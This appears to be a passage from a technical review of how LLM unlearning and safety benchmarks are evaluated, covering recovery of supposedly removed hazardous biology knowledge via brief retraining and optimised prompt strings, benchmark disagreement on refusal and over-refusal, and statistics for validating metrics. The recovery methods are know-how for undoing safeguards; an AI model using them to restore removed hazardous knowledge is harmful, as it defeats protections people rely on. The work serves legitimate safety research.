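The results for facts in the weights are more relevant to unlearning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested 20 published methods and found none that demonstrably removed the facts. The only method that hid the chosen facts while leaving the agent usable works by corrupting the input. Many of the others also failed on direct questions, a failure that TOFU or MUSE would have detected. The best method also changed when they switched base models.

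A broken agent can easily be mistaken for a successful one. In one check, Yu, Jiang and colleagues loaded a small addition to the weights, trained only on other people. The facts were available in the prompt, the texts or the database, and nobody had tried to remove them, yet the leak rate was zero in all six places. The agent had stopped following the required format on 92.8% of the questions. The researchers therefore record a collapse whenever at least half of the runs break down on either the people to forget or the people to remember.

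### Tests that teach the model

Recovery tests go further than rewording. An evaluator retrains the unlearned model, or searches for a prompt that changes its behaviour, and checks whether the knowledge comes back. The recovery is often large. In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues that Feng and colleagues cite, RMU had lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Doshi and Stickland retrained their four models on general web text, and biology accuracy returned to roughly its original level in all of them. Llama 3 with RMU had resisted every rewording, but retraining raised its accuracy to 72.0%, compared with 71.0% before unlearning.

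Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for why training on unrelated text can bring back unlearned facts. They found that making "Paris" less likely as the capital of France also made "Madrid" less likely as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly judging by the similarity of the weight changes. Unlearning seems to damage parts of the model that many facts share. Processing almost any text uses those parts, so further training repairs them and restores the hidden facts.

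In one paper's 50 unlearning runs, the unlearning achieved before retain-set error rose by 0.1% survived retraining, while later gains were usually reversible. The paper's own method avoids most of the shared damage, and much more of its effect survived retraining. These differences matter for interpreting recovery tests, because a test that brought the knowledge back after every method couldn't show whether a method had removed the knowledge or only hidden it.

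Feng and colleagues warn that a test for recovered knowledge may itself raise a model's score. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5, a small model that predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

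They attribute the rise to accidental regularities that link TOFU's fictional authors. The training may also have taught Phi-1.5 how to answer multiple-choice questions, or what correct options tend to look like. And because there are ten questions per author, the remaining questions are about new people only if the split kept each author's questions together. Under any of these explanations, an evaluator has to know how much a model with no knowledge of the facts would gain from the same training.

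A recovery test can also miss knowledge that is still there. Feng and colleagues used NPO with multiple-choice questions to unlearn knowledge from one model, and RMU with documents to do the same to another. They then retrained both models on each format. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format, so an evaluator who uses the other format may conclude too soon that the knowledge is gone.

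The scoring method also mattered. After retraining, the models regained their original accuracy when the scoring program compared the answer letters, A to D, but not when it compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. NPO's models fell particularly short on the full-text comparison.

Feng and colleagues found a similar disagreement with a test of memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio. It divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, so a high ratio suggests that the model has memorised the text. They adapted the test to 100 questions from each WMDP subject. When the model had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both slightly lowered the success rate compared with before unlearning. When it had to write the answer, RMU again lowered the rate in biology and security, but NPO tended to raise it.

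### How much information a prompt can hold

Some recovery tests leave the weights alone and use a program to search for a string of tokens that raises accuracy when placed before any question. Łucki and colleagues fitted strings of 100 tokens on fewer than ten questions and reached nearly 55% on WMDP's biology test. Feng and colleagues object that such a string might contain the answers. Choosing one of four options takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so by their estimate, answering about 1,300 questions at 55% accuracy takes

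$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The model's vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 can hold up to

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The estimate of 1,430 bits is too high, because a quarter of the answers would be right by luck. If the four options are equally likely to be correct and the answer key may have an error rate $e$, the minimum per question is

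$$2 - H(e) - e\log_2 3$$

where $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. For $e = 0.45$ this is 0.29 bits, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The string has even more spare room than Feng and colleagues thought.

But capacity is only an upper limit on what a string could contain. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and never had access to the rest of the answer key. Anything in the string that helps with the other questions must come from the model used in the search or from patterns the questions share. If it came from the unlearned model's weights, they still contained the knowledge the test is supposed to detect.

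Shared patterns are the more serious problem. The rule "pick the longest option" takes very few bits to express and scores 46% on this test. A prompt could therefore raise accuracy by changing how the model takes the test, without containing or recovering any biology. The effect of format fits this explanation. With the optimised string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets 25% on letters and almost nothing on written answers. But the string restored letter accuracy almost to the original model's level and hardly improved the written answers.

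O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in their models that had little knowledge to recover. Altering the models' internal states, with changes fitted on 32 questions, was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice accuracy but didn't work on the cloze questions. In another experiment, training on deliberately false biology texts often raised the models' scores. False texts shouldn't teach the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect the training helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

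To show that a prompt can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions. They used seven of the questions to search for a string that worked on the overfitted model, then put that string before the questions they gave the original Llama 3.2 1B. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The rise of 14 percentage points is much too large to be sampling error, and that model had not undergone unlearning, so an evaluator who sees a similar rise after unlearning can't assume that it is recovered knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show that the string carried facts about biology. The original model already knew some of the material, so the string may have helped it use that knowledge or exploit the answer options. The search for the string also ran on a model that had trained on the whole test, whereas in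 an ordinary recovery test it runs on the unlearned model. Giving the same string to a model that had never learned the biology, and asking for written answers, would help separate these explanations.

### A model that never learned the facts

As a control for their retraining test, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned their invented birthdays. It reached only 31.2% accuracy, so learning some of the birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others. A model that had learned the birthdays and then had them removed with RMU did much better after the same retraining. Its extra accuracy must have come from birthdays still in its weights.

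They report this check only for the birthdays. They have no equivalent check for the facts from pretraining, which matter more for safety, because it is hard to find a comparable model that has never read about the 20th century. For WMDP, their strict overlap filter makes it unlikely that retraining taught the model the tested facts, but it doesn't remove clues such as the length of the answer options.

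Sondej and Yang looked for such clues in a small set of WMDP's security questions. The longest option was correct on 11 of the 21 questions where retraining had raised accuracy (52%) and on one of the other seven (14%). A difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is a reason to check for the problem in a larger set, but not strong evidence of it.

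With a model that never learned the facts, an evaluator can replace the guessing level in the corrected recovery rate with something better. Let $a_U$, $a_O$ and $a_N$ be the accuracies of the unlearned model, the original model and the model that never learned the facts, all after the same retraining. The share of knowledge recovered is then

$$\frac{a_U - a_N}{a_O - a_N}$$

Suppose the unlearned model scores 62% and the original 70%. If the third model scores 31%, the recovery rate is (62 − 31)/(70 − 31) = 0.79. If it scores 46% because retraining taught it to pick the longest option, the rate is 16/24 = 0.67. Most of the knowledge came back in both cases, but if the third model scored 58%, the rate would be only 4/12 = 0.33. Deeb and Roger's conclusion about pretrained facts probably holds after the first two corrections, because they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on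 every dataset. It is less certain how much knowledge the unlearning methods had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of practice with the format alone. They trained two of their models, one with the knowledge and one pretrained on filtered data, on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after filtering out material related to biological threats. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio Robust rose by about 2 points in both. Their earlier training had already included many questions and answers, so a model without such training might gain more. Still, practice with the format is unlikely to explain a 30-point rise in a model like these.

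### Which recovery tests to trust

Recoveries are most convincing when the training text contains neither the target facts nor anything like the test. Doshi and Stickland used general web text, which nearly meets this standard. It may have mentioned a few of the facts, but 100 training steps usually restored performance, and that is very little training for learning a specialised subject. The training may also have repaired the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but guessing from clues in the options probably wouldn't have returned them so exactly to their original scores. The simplest explanation is that the biology knowledge was still in the weights.

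Retraining on other facts from the same collection, as Deeb and Roger did, is a more sensitive test because it directly reverses a habit of withholding that kind of answer, but its results are easier to misread. They are trustworthy when the facts are independent of one another and a model that never learned them (a retain model) gains little from the same training. The birthdays meet both conditions, but TOFU's facts about fictional authors seem not to. A rise on TOFU should therefore count as recovery only to the extent that it exceeds a retain model's gain, and Dorna and colleagues' relearning test includes that comparison.

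A prompt fitted on multiple-choice questions and scored by answer letter is the weakest evidence, unless the evaluator also tries the prompt on a model without the knowledge and checks written answers. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit the information they add, state how much they allowed, and report results in every format that users might encounter. Reporting every format is clearly worthwhile, but limiting the added information in bits is less useful because a string fitted on seven questions can be as long as one that encodes an answer key. Evaluators could more usefully report which questions and models they used to find the string, and how much it helps a model that never knew the answers.

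All these tests are better at exposing hidden knowledge than at proving it is gone. None of Doshi and Stickland's rewordings recovered the knowledge from Llama 3 after RMU, but brief training on ordinary web pages brought its score back.

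## Whether safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree

Unlearning could be an unusually hard case because its methods train a model until a score falls, and the score can fall while the model keeps the knowledge. Most safety benchmarks test ordinary released models, so their scores might be easier to trust. Comparing how benchmarks rank the same models is one way to check. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank the models in roughly the same order, and agree with each other more than with a test of something else.

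### Four models and two refusal benchmarks

Suppose four models take two benchmarks that are both meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, and also a general knowledge exam:

| Model | Refusal benchmark 1 | Refusal benchmark 2 | Knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (1st) | 70% (3rd) | 72% (1st) |
| B | 90% (2nd) | 88% (2nd) | 66% (3rd) |
| C | 80% (3rd) | 64% (4th) | 69% (2nd) |
| D | 60% (4th) | 92% (1st) | 50% (4th) |

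Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The four models' ranks on the two refusal benchmarks differ by 2, 0, 1 and 3. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho$ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Between benchmark 1 and the knowledge exam, the squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 0.8. Benchmark 1's ranking is therefore much closer to the exam's than to the other refusal benchmark's. A developer looking for the safest model would choose A or D depending on which refusal benchmark they used.

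The correlations don't show why the benchmarks disagree. Benchmark 1 might hide its harmful requests in complicated scenarios, so that only capable models recognize them, while model D might do well on benchmark 2 because it refuses almost everything. Four models are also far too few for a reliable correlation, since two unrelated rankings of four models have a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

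### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) compares benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept, using 53 models from 31 families. Of its 56 benchmarks, 17 cover four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 cover seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

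To assign the concepts, the researchers took a short phrase from each benchmark's own paper. For benchmarks from HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, they used the existing categories, and they grouped the others by how similar the phrases were. One paper describes a "content safety dataset" and another "safety discrimination capabilities", and both went under safety detection. Some of the groups are very broad. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both WMDP, which tests knowledge of subjects such as virology, and a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinions back to them. There is no obvious reason for a model's results on these two tests to be related.

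Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the middle one, and four on which the ranking depended on answer format. One of these asked for single-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. For the other 48 benchmarks, they report these differences and correlations, and repeat the calculation for models from before and after October 2024:

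| Comparison | All models | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus that within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average correlation within a capability concept, minus that between different ones | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Correlation of refusal with over-refusal scores | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Strength of four safety concepts' correlation with capability, minus that with other safety concepts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

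Benchmarks for the same safety concept agreed much less than benchmarks for the same capability, and the gap was wider among newer models. Benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias were the least consistent, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The capability benchmarks did agree, but a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark, so they may all measure much the same general ability.

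Over-refusal benchmarks agreed with each other more than benchmarks for most other safety concepts did. Desai and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a model's individual answers on two benchmarks better with a separate ability score for each benchmark than with one shared score. Separate scores raised the AUC of the predictions by only 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks, about the same as for capability benchmarks (0.012). The average gain for pairs within the same safety concept was 0.032. The gain was 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, which makes sense because researchers designed over-refusal tests to catch models that get good refusal scores by refusing too much.

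### How far safety scores follow general capability

The worry that safety benchmarks merely track capability is older than this study. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the weighted sum along which models differ most, and correlated it with safety scores. MT-Bench, which they count as an alignment benchmark, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another. They warn that a company could present a larger model's better scores as progress on safety. (WMDP's creators used the same MT-Bench to check that a model could still hold a conversation after unlearning, and for that purpose it is an advantage that the score follows ability.)

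In the newer study, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other safety concepts. However, the correlations differed by only 0.04 on average, so calling these benchmarks capability tests would be an exaggeration. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. This is expected for WMDP, since a model that can answer more biology questions can also answer more questions about hazardous biology.

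One WMDP result shows how a safety score can mix a model's knowledge with its willingness to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 33.4%. On an unlearning leaderboard, the model would appear to have lost most of its hazardous knowledge.

The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't tell us. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because, of the bias benchmarks in the study, the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude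 Sonnet 4.6 reported only BBQ accuracy.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the models people want to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that saturation depends on the models and can happen well below a perfect score. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

Safety leaderboards have the same problem. HELM Safety, also from Stanford, averages five datasets into a single score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audited its results for 81 models. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure what the paper calls harmful refusal, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. On three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94.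 Only HarmBench, with an average of 0.67, still distinguished between the models.

When scores are this close together, chance can decide the order. On a test of 100 questions, a model that passes 93% of such questions in the long run will usually score between 88% and 98%. Differences between the rankings on two saturated tests would therefore mostly be noise. Saturation also makes the overall score less sensitive to differences on the remaining tests. If two models differ by 0.30 on HarmBench and score the same on the other four datasets, their HELM Safety scores differ by only 0.06.

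A saturated test can't show that one leading model refuses harmful requests more reliably than another, but it can still be useful for testing weaker models or checking that a new model hasn't become much worse.

### Whether HarmBench measures one property

Stewart and colleagues worked mainly with HarmBench and examined whether its score reflects a single property. They used 398 of its prompts: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded each response, which passed only if both gave it full marks.

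Models may fail different prompts simply because some prompts are harder. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, allows for this. In a common version, the probability that model $i$ passes prompt $j$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $a_j$ is how sharply the prompt separates models. If $\theta$ = 1 and $a$ = 1, the model passes a prompt of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. One value of $\theta$ can't describe a model that passes the hard copyright prompts but fails easy direct requests, if other models do the reverse.

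Stewart and colleagues therefore hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them, using either one value of $\theta$ per model or a separate value for each type of prompt. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better. The best version with one value reached 0.322, and the version with three reached 0.258. This means the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. Using seven values, one for each topic, was barely better than using three (0.255).

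The copyright prompts account for much of this. Models' refusal of direct requests correlated at 0.785 with their refusal of requests in context, but at only 0.451 with their copyright results. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright results mostly depend on which texts a model has memorised. A model can pass by refusing to recite a novel or by not knowing it, the same ambiguity that affects unlearning scores.

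Without the copyright prompts, separate values for direct and contextual requests still helped, but only slightly (from 0.293 to 0.278). This is weak evidence for two different properties. Part of the gain may come from a poor fit of the single-value formula used in this comparison. On the full set, that formula fitted the data worse than a simpler formula that it includes as a special case, which shouldn't happen if the software finds the best fit.

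The audit's other test compares models from different developers. If only harmful refusal matters, two models with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall tendency to refuse, and 13 of the 398 prompts still showed a difference too large to attribute to chance. When they matched the models separately for each type of prompt, only one prompt still showed such a difference.

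The drop from 13 to one fits the idea that the single score mixes several properties, but it doesn't prove it, because the separate scores come from the same prompts and may absorb real differences between the developers. A gap in average scores doesn't by itself make individual prompts stand out. Closed models passed 78% of prompts and open models 51%, but no prompt stood out after the researchers matched the models.

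### When benchmarks have good reason to disagree

Desai and colleagues don't treat low agreement as evidence that benchmarks are bad, because a safety concept may have several parts. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that needn't rise and fall together. Doctors wouldn't discard one sign because it didn't match another. Refusing a blunt request, resisting a trick and recognising danger in another language could likewise be separate parts of refusal.

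In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four agent safety benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings match. W was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. But the benchmarks cover different dangers: harmful orders from the user, malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool results, and pressure to break rules to meet a target. A model might handle one well and another badly.

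Benchmarks that target the same behaviour can agree. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). After adjusting for scores on two knowledge exams, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but it is evidence against the view that safety is too vague to measure.

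This defence works only for benchmarks whose makers say which part they measure. If a developer reports one refusal score as evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in general, low agreement with other refusal benchmarks undermines the claim, even if every benchmark is sound.

Noise is a less interesting reason for disagreement. Suppose each of two benchmarks would have a correlation of only 0.7 with a repeat of itself. Even if both measure exactly the same property, the correlation to expect between them is about

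$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.7} = 0.7$$

Noise of this size could lower a correlation somewhat, but it wouldn't explain the many pairs of safety benchmarks near zero.

### When agreement is misleading

High agreement can come from how questions are asked and scored. Desai and colleagues examined several bias benchmarks that report separate results for gender and race. A benchmark's gender score correlated far more strongly with its own race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, their gender scores should have resembled each other more closely.

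Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that use a language model as the judge tended to rank models alike. Once the researchers took this into account, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with refusal tests that ask for written answers. The effects of format and concept are hard to separate in this analysis, though, because most of the refusal benchmarks use a judge and the reasoning benchmarks don't. The bias results are better evidence because the same benchmark covers both groups.

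Benchmarks may also miss the same risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks with prompts fixed in advance. Two benchmarks built from the same familiar attacks could rank models identically and both miss a new attack.

### Which models researchers compare

The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off, in which the models that did best on AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless records of agents' actions as harmless (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

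The apparent link with capability was just as unstable. The correlation between recognising harmless records and scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, was 0.85 for their first nine models and 0.16 for 20. It also depended on the metric, and was 0.71 for the 20 models when they scored the same benchmark by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records.

Correlations between unrelated benchmarks vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ across $n$ models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family resemble one another and so aren't fully independent. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families. Their main results also hold for both older and newer models, which makes it less likely that the results depend on which models were chosen.

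Even so, these results may not apply to unlearning. The 53 models include some with half a billion parameters and one with 685 billion, and such large differences in ability make it easier for two benchmarks to agree. Someone choosing an unlearning method compares versions of a single model, which may differ only in how each method removed or hid the same facts. Two benchmarks could agree closely on the 53 models and still rank those versions differently.

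## What evidence would show that a metric works beyond its own benchmark

Agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence for a metric, because both may be wrong in the same way. It is better to test the metric on models whose knowledge the evaluator controls. Dorna and colleagues did this with TOFU, but it would be better to use several datasets. The evaluator would choose the metric and its cut-off using some of the datasets, then check whether both still work on the rest.

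### A study on six datasets

Nobody has yet run such a study for unlearning metrics. It could look like this:

| Facts | How models learn them | Links between facts | Models without the facts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Fine-tuning | Few | Same training, without these authors | Setting the cut-off |
| News articles | Fine-tuning | Some | Same training, without these articles | Setting the cut-off |
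| Invented families and companies | Fine-tuning | Many | Same training, without these facts | Testing |
| Invented biographies | Pretraining | Few | Twin model pretrained without them | Testing |
| Medicine | Pretraining | Many | Model pretrained on filtered text | Testing |
| Hazardous biology | Pretraining | Many | Model pretrained on filtered text | Testing |

The split reflects how people already check a metric on fine-tuned facts and then use it on pretrained ones. Each dataset would have long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice versions of the same questions, to separate the effects of format and subject.

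Besides models with and without the facts, the study needs models in which the facts are hidden but recoverable, such as those Deeb and Roger built by unlearning birthdays in only half of a model's layers. It also needs models that never learned the facts but went through unlearning anyway. If the scores of these models fall too, removing the facts can't be the cause, since they had none to remove.

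Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran something close to this last control in *DETER*. They pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on text without medical documents, then applied RMU to it. Before RMU, the model's loss (prediction error) on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.27 higher than that of a model trained on the unfiltered text. After RMU, it was 4.69 higher. Yet the amount of training the filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did rose only from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens. Much of the extra loss probably came from disruption rather than lost knowledge.

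Before scoring the models, the evaluator has to confirm that they are what they are supposed to be. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) proposes three checks. First, the model must have learned the forget set, with no duplicate questions in the retain set. Second, the scoring program must recognise correct answers. Third, the training code must do what the researchers intended.

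They found realistic failures of all three. MMBench, for example, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split also put about half of the forget questions in the retain set. MLLMU, the benchmark used to grade metrics for models that take images and text, failed the memorisation check under their training recipe, with a gap of 0.13 against the required 0.15. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but this result supports the suspicion that the AUCs in that earlier study were low partly because the models had hardly learned the facts.

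With suitable models, the study has five steps, and four of them can each expose one of the transfer failures:

1. Fix the metric, its direction, the sampling settings and the cut-off on the first two datasets, and publish them before scoring the other four.
2. On each test dataset, compute the AUC between models with and without the facts. An AUC clearly below 0.5 means that the order has reversed.
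3. Apply the cut-off unchanged and count both kinds of error. If the AUC is high but there are many errors, the threshold has shifted.
4. Score the models with hidden facts and the ones that had nothing to unlearn, and include an unlearning method that nobody used when designing the metric. If hidden facts look like missing facts, or disruption looks like forgetting, the score has come to mean something else.
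5. Repeat the scoring with only the inputs a developer would have. A metric that can't run without a retain model is missing a necessary input.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* recommends a cut-off of 0.77 to practitioners, based only on TOFU. The third step would be a useful test of that cut-off.

Evaluations should report results for each dataset separately. If a metric has AUCs of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40 on four test datasets, the average is a respectable 0.83, even though the metric does worse than chance on the fourth.

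### Finding models that never learned the facts

The last two rows of the study are the hardest to fill because retraining is expensive. Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute for a retrained model, and there are three main candidates.

**Models pretrained on filtered data** come closest to the real thing. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The results depend on how they asked the questions:

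| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice without shortcut questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

On the second test, the filtered model does no better than guessing, so it looks like a good reference. On the first, it keeps more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That could come from leftover knowledge or from skill at multiple-choice tests, so a metric that assigns this model some knowledge of biology wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

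The filtered model resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times more than existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score alone. But the unfiltered model is a weak example of one that has the knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached about 50% on the full biology test.

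Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data while trying to keep biology text. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

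Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest caution about those compute figures, which measure knowledge by how well a model predicts text. Their filter removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. But their 1-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data caught up with the unfiltered one on medical papers after further training on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model can't learn much medicine from so little text. Either the filter had left a good deal of medical knowledge in place, or most of the gap came from unfamiliarity with how medical papers are written.

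Filters also miss some documents they should remove and remove some they should keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling text accurately at scale as the main challenge. The missed documents can still teach the model, and the unnecessary removals deprive it of other knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model also had a 0.44 higher loss on biology questions, about a third of the increase on medical questions. A metric could therefore distinguish the filtered model from the unfiltered one by detecting missing biology knowledge instead of missing medical knowledge.

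The other weakness is that reference models take a lot of computation to train. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, but each additional reference model needs its own pretraining run of about 3 × 10²² operations. Their main comparison of filters has one unfiltered model and four filtered ones, so a useless metric would rank the unfiltered model first one time in five by chance. They have released 18 models, including versions saved partway through training and versions with further safeguards. Other researchers can start from these, but many of the models share most of their training.

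An experimenter can train many small models from scratch, because each takes little compute, and can know exactly what data they were trained on, as with Behemoth's arbitrary codes. But small models may learn too little for the test to work. Rathi and Radford tried their medical exams on models below 1.8 billion parameters and found that even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect.

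Results can also change with model size. Glarou and Jaggi's own method alternates ordinary pretraining with steps that make medical text less probable. Compared with filtering alone, it tripled the training needed to catch up on medical papers in their smallest model (113 million parameters) and multiplied it by 20 in their largest. RMU's effect stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 times at every size. Validating a metric only on the small models would therefore test it where the two methods differ least.

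**Facts that postdate a model's training** are facts the model certainly never read. MUSE used recent news in this way. It is hard to find a matching model that did learn them. If the experimenter fine-tunes a model on the news, it hasn't learned the facts naturally. The developer's next model will differ in size, training data and much else, and a metric might separate the two models for any of those reasons. Some later events are also easy to guess, such as the winner of an election with a clear favourite. Hazardous biology is mostly old knowledge, so this substitute can't cover the case that matters most here.

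The best plan is probably to use the first two together. Many small models would give a reasonably precise estimate of how well the metric works, and a few large filtered ones would show whether it still works in realistic conditions. If the two results differ by more than chance would produce, the large models should count for more.

### How precise an AUC is

An AUC based on a few dozen models is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. If $A$ is the AUC, and there are $n_1$ models with the knowledge and $n_0$ without it,

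$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random models with the knowledge both score above one without it, and $Q_2$ the chance that one model with the knowledge scores above two without it. Extraction strength had an AUC of 0.92 in Dorna and colleagues' test, with 30 models in each group. This gives $Q_1$ = 0.852 and $Q_2$ = 0.882, so

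$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.074 + 0.158 + 1.023}{900}} \approx 0.037$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 0.85 to 0.99. Seven of the 12 metrics tested have AUCs in that range.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes the models are independent. Each group of 30 comes from only 15 training runs, with one copy saved after five passes over the data and another after ten. If the two copies from a run always scored the same, each group would effectively contain 15 models, and the standard error would be 0.054. If the two copies' scores have correlation $r$, the group is equivalent to roughly $30/(1+r)$ independent models. All the runs also start from the same base model, so adding more runs would provide no evidence about other base models.

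Comparing two metrics on the same models requires a paired test. The truth ratio had an AUC of 0.95, which is 0.03 above extraction strength, and the same formula gives it a standard error of about 0.030. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\, SE_1 SE_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the two AUCs. If the metrics had been tested on separate sets of models, $\rho$ would be 0 and the standard error 0.048. On the same models, an unusually hard case tends to lower both AUCs. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.022. The interval for the difference then runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so even the paired comparison wouldn't establish which metric is better.

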